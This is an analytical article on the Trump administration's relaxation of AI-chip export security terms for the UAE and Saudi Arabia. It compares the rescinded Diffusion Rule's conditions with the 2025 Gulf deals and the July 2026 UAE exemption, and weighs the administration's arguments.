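# The Trump administration's case for selling AI chips to the Gulf on lighter security terms

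## What did Washington require of Gulf chip buyers before May 2025, and what did it drop?

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced the end of a Biden-era rule on foreign sales of AI chips, and in the same week agreed to large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. AI chips are processors for training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Under the abandoned rule, a foreign buyer seeking them in bulk would have had to accept a long list of security conditions. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, have argued that American market share in the Gulf is itself a security gain, and that the deals do enough to keep chips out of Chinese hands. Critics say the administration gave up the safeguards. Who is right depends partly on what the safeguards were and whether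 they ever applied to anyone.

### Licences, and how chips abroad could help China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. It issues export licences, which permit the shipment of a controlled item to a named buyer and can carry conditions. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800.

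A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could help China in three ways. The simplest is diversion, which means physically moving chips from the approved buyer to a forbidden one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Biden-era rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites in its preamble press and other open reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

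A Chinese company can use AI chips abroad without smuggling them, by renting computing power over a network. Lawyers doubted for years that the chip rules covered this remote access, since renting out a machine is not obviously an export, and BIS did not write a control specifically for it until November 2026.

Another risk is theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can send it anywhere in the world at once. Guards and chip counts protect well against diversion but do very little to prevent misuse of rented servers or theft of weights, so each security condition has to be assessed separately.

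### The licence requirement of 2023, and Microsoft's deal with G42

The first chip controls, in October 2022, covered China and certain blacklisted companies. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to many more countries, using existing country groups. One of these, Country Group D:4, covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology and includes both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. From November 2023, anyone shipping an H100 to either country needed a licence. The rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

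BIS published no list of requirements for Gulf data centres with the 2023 rule. It could set conditions case by case, and it does not normally publish them.

The best-known Gulf arrangement of the Biden years came out of that kind of negotiation. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese firms, and G42 promised to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. The two companies also signed a binding agreement that gave security assurances to both governments, but did not publish its text. The idea of trading access for negotiated, largely private assurances therefore predates the Trump administration, and the Microsoft arrangement looks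 more like the 2025 deals in form than like the rule that came between them.

In October 2024, BIS began letting data centres apply to become "validated end users". Operators that passed vetting and accepted security conditions could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Biden administration's last chip rule built on this programme.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by country. Eighteen favoured countries, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying more or less freely. The existing near-ban stayed in place for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and all remaining countries formed a middle group. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's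 online archive of AI laws, reproduces the list of favoured countries. The list includes no Gulf state, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle group with Poland, Israel and India.

Buyers in the middle group faced caps, which BIS set in TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's summary, cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals about 1,700 advanced chips. Each chip in that estimate is equivalent to one H100, and the other figures below use the same ratio.

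| Route into a middle-group country | Cap | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders under a licence exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after assurances between governments | Up to 1,580 million TPP for the whole country | 100,000 |
| Approved "national" operator | 5,064 million TPP per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 |
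| Approved "universal" operator | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

Newer chips score much higher than the H100 (Nvidia's B200 scores more than twice as high), so the same caps would have allowed fewer of them.

The rule limited each country to 50,000 chips under ordinary licences. Chips going to approved operators did not count towards that limit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A Gulf company such as G42 could apply to be a national operator, with an allowance that started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 270,000 by the end of 2026. Morrison Foerster describes these allowances as one generation behind what BIS thought the most advanced models would need. A large American cloud company could apply to be a universal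 operator and put up to 7% of its computing power in the UAE, if it kept no more than a quarter of the total outside the favoured countries and at least half in the United States.

The Gulf could therefore buy large volumes of chips if buyers accepted the security conditions. BIS wrote in the preamble that it wanted the low default cap to push buyers towards accepting them. A national operator also needed its government to reach an arrangement with Washington first.

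### What an approved data centre had to do

These are the main conditions in the rule's text. "Embargoed country" here means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Area | Duty on the approved operator |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Show that no one in an embargoed country could control or influence the company; report stakes, loans and joint ventures from there |
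| Military ties | Have no ties, joint research included, to military or military-intelligence users as the export rules define them |
| Chinese equipment | End any dependence on advanced chips and networking gear from companies based in embargoed countries |
| Custody of chips | Keep a chain of custody in transit; report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days; get BIS's permission before passing chips to anyone in or from an embargoed country; dispose of old chips in a way that BIS can verify |
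| Location of chips | For national operators, show BIS a way to verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers |
| Customers and uses | For national operators, give BIS a list of customers; for all, keep out military and intelligence bodies of embargoed countries and prevent use for censorship or unlawful surveillance |
| Buildings | No windows in the core server areas; guards patrolling around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response; procedures against seizure of the chips |
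| Cyber-security | Meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, with a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor; detect tampering; log usage |
| Staff | Deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country; vet former employees of companies based there; run a programme against insider threats |
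| Reporting | Count chips facility by facility twice a year; keep records for five years; open records and sites to BIS |

Operators had until January 2026 to meet the cyber-security, building and staff standards. An operator that broke the conditions risked losing its approved status and, as a result, its access to future chips.

The Diffusion Rule also limited what an approved operator could do with the chips. Without BIS's permission, it could not train a frontier model in the Gulf or rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside the favoured countries. It could fine-tune such a model if the extra work took no more than a quarter of the original training. BIS did not restrict running finished models for customers, and wrote that it would do so abroad only if the same restriction applied inside the United States. The rule was strict about diversion and quite strict about frontier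 training, but it left considerable remote access unrestricted. Under this text, a civilian Chinese company could still have rented chips in Abu Dhabi to run a model, or to train one below the frontier.

For the first time, BIS required a licence to export AI model weights, under a new control category numbered 4E091. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations whose developers keep the weights private. It exempted openly published weights and any private model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published one. BIS would presumptively deny a licence for any company from outside the favoured countries. Microsoft could thus have stored a frontier model in its own Gulf data centre, if the site met the security standards, but G42 could not have expected to receive a copy.

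Operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and measure how fast information could flow out through every connection to those devices. If an intruder could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a tightly defined interface.

### How the rule ended

These requirements never bound a Gulf buyer, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave as the main reasons that the rule would have stifled innovation by imposing burdensome requirements on companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement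 staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule later. On the same day, it published guidance on how companies could spot diversion, along with a warning about the consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

The press release did not repeal the regulation, and the text remained in place for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office in November 2025 to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. Pillsbury said companies were left to judge the risk themselves in the meantime. A follow-up rule went to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

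The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed provisions of the Diffusion Rule in a separate measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The measure took effect on 19 November 2026, and in it BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS deleted most of the rule, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and worldwide American jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

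The 2023 licence requirement remained after Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, which was meant to absorb it. Within days of the announcement, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that the earlier rules were still in effect. But the legal position was less clear for the most powerful chips, because the Diffusion Rule had replaced the older requirement for country groups such as D:4 with a worldwide one, which BIS was now declining to enforce. In 2026 BIS had to issue guidance on the limits of this non-enforcement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that it never covered shipments to China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The November 2026 rule put the country-group requirement back into the text.

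In May 2025 BIS dropped the published caps, the common set of security conditions and the control on model weights. In practice, sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed its permission. BIS could approve or refuse each sale and attach conditions to it, so the deals that President Trump announced in the Gulf that week needed approval before chips could ship. In July 2026 BIS began to exempt named buyers in the UAE from this requirement.

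## What was agreed with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and on what security terms?

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the week that BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. In Riyadh, most of the AI announcements came from companies. Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a state-backed AI company that Saudi Arabia had just launched, and that the total could reach several hundred thousand over five years. In Abu Dhabi, on 15 May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, along with plans for a very large data-centre campus.

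### The Abu Dhabi campus

The US Department of Commerce released two short texts on the UAE agreement. According to its *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles and eventually have 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, starting with a 1GW data centre. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The computing power would go to American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) and to "approved cloud service providers", though Commerce did not explain who would approve them.

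In the same release, the UAE promised "stringent measures" against diversion, and the two governments said they would work together to improve checks on who the customers are. Lutnick added that American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology", but he did not list the guarantees.

The other text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. In it, the governments agreed that the campus would meet "robust US security standards", without naming any, and that a working group would start monitoring progress within 30 days. Neither text mentions model weights or who may train frontier models on the campus.

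Two weeks after the trip, the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave a fuller public account of the terms. His *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) said that approved Emirati organisations would keep American technology inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", follow physical and cyber-security protocols, and face regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. These terms sound a lot like the Diffusion Rule, which also relied on outside assessors and inspections. But Al Otaiba did not say which standard the auditors would apply, how often they would come, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

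According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. That promise is known only from press reports and appears in neither Commerce text.

Under the framework, the UAE also promised to invest in American digital infrastructure, and Washington agreed to make the approval of such investments more efficient. During the trip, the White House described the commitment as American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that part of the money would go to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (July 2026) states that the UAE reaffirmed its promise of "matching investments". It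 gives no amounts or dates, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the UAE is keeping that promise.

### How many chips fit in 5 gigawatts

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated in May 2025 that 5GW could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That works out to 2 kilowatts a chip, of which the B200 itself draws about 1 kilowatt. The rest goes to the other parts of the servers, the network, cooling and losses in the power supply.

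At the same rate, the first 1GW would hold about 500,000 chips. The press reported during the trip that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, which would fill the campus in about five years. That makes the figure plausible, but neither Commerce text gives any number of chips.

The Diffusion Rule would have prevented a campus of that size, at least for years. A B200 counts for more than two H100s on BIS's scale, so the full campus would hold the equivalent of more than 5 million H100s. G42 could have brought in at most about 320,000 by 2027 as an approved national operator. American cloud companies would have had to supply nearly all the rest, and each could have placed no more than 7% of its computing power in the UAE. To stay within that limit, they would together have needed the equivalent of roughly 70 million H100s worldwide.

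### The approvals of 2025

Microsoft received export licences from the new administration before G42 did. It said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had in September approved shipments equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for its UAE data centres. Microsoft had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden-era licences.

G42 and Humain got their approvals on 19 November 2025, a date that Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported for Bloomberg. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 2 kilowatts a chip that is about 70 megawatts (MW), or 1.4% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. (GB300s draw somewhat more power than B200s, so the true share is a little higher.)

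Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. Public information does not show whether BIS was explaining finished conditions to the companies or still negotiating them after announcing the approvals.

On the same day, the ambassador wrote in another statement, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), that the two countries were setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access. His mention of models suggests that the parties had at least discussed protecting model weights, but he again gave no details.

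The quantities alone do not show that Washington had become more generous. A GB300 scores nearly four times as high as an H100, so 35,000 of them equal about 130,000 H100s. That is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole of the UAE under ordinary licences, even if the two governments had exchanged assurances. But the rule would have let an approved national operator import about twice that amount by the end of 2026. G42 could have received these chips under Biden's rule if it had accepted the long list of conditions, so the comparison depends on how many of those conditions BIS wrote into the licence.

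### Humain since the approval

Humain has chips running in Saudi Arabia. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported the companies' announcement at the end of August that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Commerce set its ceiling as the "equivalent" of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, so AMD's chips may well count towards it, though the companies did not say which licence they had used.

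Humain's plans are much larger than its known approval. It wants to build more than 6GW of data centers in Saudi Arabia and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in a Saudi business newspaper. Humain said the work was on schedule despite the war with Iran. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 6GW would power about 3 million chips, more than eighty times what Commerce approved in November 2025. No larger approval for Humain appears to be public, and Saudi Arabia has not received the treatment the UAE got in July 2026.

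### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS changed its treatment of the UAE through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), citing the US-UAE military partnership and Emirati support in the Iran war. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the rule also eased exports of military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft.

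BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4, the missile-technology list that had brought it under the chip controls in 2023, to Country Group A:5, a favoured group. On its own, this would have freed nearly every buyer in the UAE from the chip licence requirement, because BIS was not enforcing the requirement for countries in A:5. BIS therefore made the UAE an exception and kept the requirement there, but exempted a list of approved entities. A shipment is exempt only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are approved.

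| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
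| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications |
| Everyone else | No | May apply to join the list |

A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within five more days. BIS said it would weigh American security and foreign-policy interests along with the applicant's compliance record. The Defense and Energy departments also review ordinary licence applications, but the new procedure gives neither a stated role.

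The promise to MGX drew political attention because the firm had used a stablecoin linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, as ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts. The promise is legally weaker than a place on the list. It appears only in the preamble, so MGX still needs a licence for each transaction, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

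The rule sets no limit on the number of chips for approved entities and does not require them to guard a site, meet a cyber-security standard, protect model weights or report where the chips are. BIS normally puts such duties in a licence, which these buyers no longer need. BIS kept its general controls on end uses and end users, which can still require a licence if, for example, the chips are for a Chinese-owned company. In November 2026 it added a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies worldwide. Approval does not override it, so it should also bind G42 and the American companies in the UAE.

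Companies may have duties beyond those in the rule. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have already built compliance systems to meet the stricter American requirements attached to earlier authorisations. The conditions of G42's 2025 licence presumably still apply to the chips it bought under that licence. The two governments may also have agreed privately that the Regulated Technology Environment covers new chips. If so, BIS chose not to put that requirement in the rule, which would have made a breach easier to punish.

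The July rule also departs from how Lutnick presented the deal. In May 2025 he said American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE, and Commerce said the computing power on the campus was for hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Since July 2026 the Emirati armed forces have been able to import chips directly without a licence. So has G42, whether for its own data centres or an American partner's.

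Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, Morgan Lewis reports. The firm expects the UAE rule to become the model for other Gulf partners. For now, sales to Saudi buyers still require a licence.

### Can G42 become an American company?

BIS put G42 and Core42 on the list for 270 days. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply for approval through the 30-day procedure. BIS did not define the phrase, but in other chip rules it looks at where a company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered.

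G42 has considered selling some shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A minority sale would probably not pass a headquarters test. Reuters describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he would have to give up much more than that for the company to be American in any ordinary sense. But BIS can define the headquarters test as it likes, extend the deadline by notice, or approve G42 again. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over G42, but how much depends on whether G42 believes BIS would let the approval lapse.

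### The campus at the end of 2026

Construction of the first 1GW, known as Stargate UAE, began in 2025 at a planned cost of $30 billion. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the first 200MW, with room for about 100,000 chips, was due by the end of the year. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still called the campus "planned" in late October, and it appears that no one had announced the opening of the first 200MW by early December.

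The rest of the project may be spread across several sites instead of one campus. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project after Iranian missiles and drones hit data centres in the Gulf. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of sites across the country, perhaps with some of it underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. More sites would mean more places to guard and, if the unpublished terms require a chip count, more for American inspectors to visit.

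### Are the terms lighter?

The table compares the main conditions of the Diffusion Rule with what is public about the Gulf terms. "Absent" means the condition is not in the published rule, and "unknown" means the licence or agreement could contain it.

| Condition in the Diffusion Rule | Partnership and November 2025 approvals | UAE exemption since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on chips | Present: 35,000 GB300s for each company | Absent |
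| Limits on Chinese ownership and influence | Unknown | Absent as a standing duty; BIS vets new applicants |
| Removal of Chinese equipment | Unknown | Absent |
| Custody and location of chips | Unknown | Absent |
| Checks on customers | Present as a promise for the UAE campus; details unknown | Present in part: all end users need approval, and general controls apply |
| Building and cyber-security standards | Present in general words; standard unknown | Absent |
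| Reporting and audits | Present; contents unknown | Absent, apart from ordinary export records |
| Limits on frontier training | Unknown | Absent |
| Protection of model weights | Unknown | Absent |

Since July 2026, the published terms for approved buyers in the UAE have been lighter than those of the Diffusion Rule. BIS replaced a ceiling and detailed duties with a list of companies and agencies it trusts. The terms are also lighter than the practice the Diffusion Rule was meant to replace, because the 2023 requirement let BIS attach conditions to each sale. The change may matter little for Microsoft or Google, which have their own strong reasons to protect their data centres, but it matters more for G42, which the Diffusion Rule would have required to prove its independence from China and open its sites to BIS.

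The November 2025 approvals are harder to judge because the terms of the two licences are secret. BIS could have included all of the Diffusion Rule's requirements, or gone further. Secrecy is not in itself a sign of laxity, as it was normal in the Biden years too, but it leaves Lutnick's "strong security guarantees" without public proof. In Saudi Arabia, where Humain still needs licences, the administration has not shown what security it requires, so critics cannot show that it has lowered its requirements.

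## Does selling more chips to the Gulf strengthen the American position?

The administration's officials argue that the United States becomes more secure when Gulf states run their AI on American chips. If they are right, some extra risk of leakage to China might be worth accepting. They have not set out the argument in one document, but four claims come up repeatedly:

- Washington never meant its chip controls for friendly countries. Sacks said so in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, as Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters.
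- Countries that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. The chip industry was making this claim at the time, according to the same report, and some supporters of the UAE deal adopted it.
- American technology will become the world's standard if enough countries build on it. In March 2026 Sacks called the decision to sell chips to the UAE a turning point in this effort, according to Combs, in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.
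- Gulf money adds to computing power in the United States. Lutnick told senators on 4 June 2025 that the UAE would have to build American data centres for as many chips as it bought, according to Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, a transcript of the hearing.

In July 2026 BIS added another reason, the UAE's help in the war with Iran.

### Were the controls meant for friends?

Sacks said in Riyadh that the Diffusion Rule grew out of a policy of keeping advanced chips away from "countries of concern", and that nobody had intended that policy to cover allies and partners. Combs reports in *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* that two months later Sacks pointed out that the United States already had hostile relations with Iran, on one side of the Persian Gulf, and asked whether it had to "alienate everybody". Lutnick told the Senate that Poland's prime minister had "hunted me down"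 to complain about his country's tier under the rule.

The diplomatic complaint seems fair, since Poland is a NATO ally and the rule put it in the same group as the UAE. But the Biden administration restricted sales to Poland because it worried that chips in third countries could end up serving Chinese users, not because it thought Poland was hostile. A friendly government is more likely to try to prevent that, but it may still fail.

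The Trump administration has since used the same reasoning. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore hosts American warships. Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to Morrison Foerster, BIS exempted sales to companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports them.

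The administration no longer treats friendship as enough, so it would need to show that the UAE is a safer destination than Singapore. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS praised the UAE's export controls and noted that it has its own export control officer there, but it did not compare the UAE's risk with any other country's.

### Could Huawei have filled the orders?

Huawei makes the Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that "most or all" of them would go to companies in China, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Lutnick gave senators about the same number.

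An Ascend chip is also much weaker than a current Nvidia chip. Feith (2026), who had worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited estimates for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It counted output in units of Nvidia's B300, the processor in its GB300 systems. The table compares these estimates with the Gulf orders. The 2025 row is a rough conversion of Kessler's ceiling using Feith's ratio.

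| Quantity | B300s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Huawei's maximum output, 2025 | 25,000 to 40,000 |
| Huawei's estimated output, 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 |
| US output, 2026 | 6,890,000 |
| Approved for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 70,000 |
| Reported annual allowance for the UAE | 500,000 |

Huawei could not have replaced the November 2025 approvals with its entire 2025 output. In 2026 it could perhaps have done so by giving up at least 44% of its production. It could not have come close to the 500,000 chips a year that the press reported for the UAE. (Those would probably have been a mix of Nvidia models, so the last row is approximate.)

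Chinese AI companies are also short of chips, and Feith notes that they routinely say so. Every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped to Abu Dhabi would have left one fewer for Chinese developers. For Washington, that would have partly made up for losing the sale.

At the June 2025 hearing, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, told Lutnick that he disagreed with those who said China would supply the UAE if America didn't. Lutnick didn't defend the claim. When asked how many advanced chips China was making, he said, "They say they're making them and they are not", then put the number at about 200,000.

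The claim is more plausible as a forecast. Kessler warned Congress against taking "too much comfort" from Huawei's low output, because China was investing huge amounts and catching up quickly. Data centres last for years, and a Gulf company that trained its engineers on Huawei's software might stay with it. Huawei could also enter the market by supplying a government ministry with a few thousand chips rather than equipping a whole campus. But Feith expected the gap in chip performance to widen, possibly to a factor of 17 by 2027, so there was probably no need to hurry.

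The possibility that Huawei will become a serious competitor later supports selling American chips to the Gulf, but does little to justify lighter security terms. A buyer with no comparable supplier is in a weak position to refuse inspections or limits on its customers, so Washington could have asked for many such conditions in 2025 and still kept the business.

### Market share, or control of the computing power?

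The argument about standards concerns software as much as chips. Developers write AI programs with tools made for particular chips, and Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, are the most widely used. The more people use them, the more programs and trained engineers there are, and the more expensive it becomes to switch. The administration wants the same effect for the whole "American AI stack", its phrase for American chips, cloud services and models sold together. Chip sales also pay for the next generation of chips.

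The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University described the administration's approach as a gamble that revenue and innovation from competing with Chinese companies would outweigh the greater risk of leaks. It was unsure whether the gamble was wise, but thought the decision would be almost impossible to reverse once the hardware was abroad. In November, BIS (2026) repeated the administration's commitment to the "global adoption of American technology" while announcing new limits on remote access.

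Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in 2025 that the administration was using the wrong measure, Nvidia's share of chip sales. In his view, what matters is who has the computing power and what they do with it, and market share is a poor guide to either. A thousand Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi add the same amount to American market share whether OpenAI, G42 or a Chinese company uses them, but the consequences for American security differ greatly depending on the user.

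Lutnick had a decent answer to this. He told senators that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centre and the cloud service. "So we control it while it's over there," he said. Under this version of the policy, the chips would be in the Gulf, but American companies, which Washington can regulate, would decide who used them.

The July 2026 rule undercuts his answer, because G42 and the Emirati armed forces can now import chips and run them without an American operator. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that Washington gave away control over computing power, possibly one of its most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years. The United States still has some control, because chips age quickly and G42 will want new ones, which Washington could withhold by changing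 the rule. But withdrawing a standing exemption is a bigger diplomatic step than declining to approve the next licence.

The market-share argument also depends on Huawei being able to supply the Gulf in quantity. If it could not, American companies already had nearly all of the Gulf market for advanced chips and would have kept it under stricter terms. Easier terms may increase the number of chips sold, but they can add little to a share that is already close to 100%.

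Selling American chips also doesn't guarantee that buyers will use American models. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anyone can download such models and run them on Nvidia hardware. The administration's argument is strongest for chips and the software closest to them, and weaker for the rest of the stack, such as models.

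### Do chips pull the Gulf away from China?

The deals might also strengthen Gulf states' loyalty to the United States. Washington has some reason to expect this from the UAE, since G42 had already promised to remove Huawei equipment under its 2024 agreement with Microsoft. Almheiri (2026), in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, wrote that the UAE was "all in on the United States" in AI, but she is the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, so one would expect her to say so.

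Other evidence suggests that Gulf states are keeping useful ties with both the United States and China. Senate Democrats complained in May 2025 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with China's military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. At the June hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen mentioned the UAE's recent Falcon Shield exercises with China and its talk of a "golden era" in relations. All of this either came before the deals or overlapped with the talks, so it shows the UAE's starting position but not whether the chips changed anything.

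The July 2026 rule is a slightly better test, because Washington could have asked for more in return. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The UAE may have made private promises, and its reported agreement to cut AI ties with China might already cover the main American demands. But Washington has not shown what it got for giving up much of its bargaining power.

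Just Security also points to Gulf investments in France. MGX put more money into a Paris data centre project anchored by Mistral, a French AI developer, and the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. This suggests that Gulf states don't want to depend entirely on America. But the investments are less worrying than the military exercises because they hardly help China.

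Some Republicans in Congress were also unwilling to rely on the loyalty argument without safeguards. The House Select Committee on China (2025) published a letter to Lutnick that praised the UAE deal for its potential to reinforce American dominance, "accompanied by appropriate guardrails".

### Does a chip in Abu Dhabi mean one fewer in Texas?

Lutnick and Coons agreed at the hearing that more than half of the world's AI computing power should be in the United States. Coons worried that the UAE deal would leave America dependent on computing power in the Middle East. At the end of July 2025, Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, asked that the replacement for the Diffusion Rule keep its incentives for companies to hold most of their computing power at home. The administration later abandoned the replacement rule.

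A Gulf sale displaces an American one when chips are scarce, and the UAE's promised investment in the United States can't make up for that. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 more chips and American buyers want all of them. If 50 go to Abu Dhabi and Emirati money pays for the other 50 in Texas, the UAE has matched its purchase exactly, but the United States still has 50 fewer chips than it would have had. The investment could help if chips are plentiful and American developers lack money for buildings and power plants, because it could then pay for 50 chips' worth of capacity that nobody would otherwise have built.

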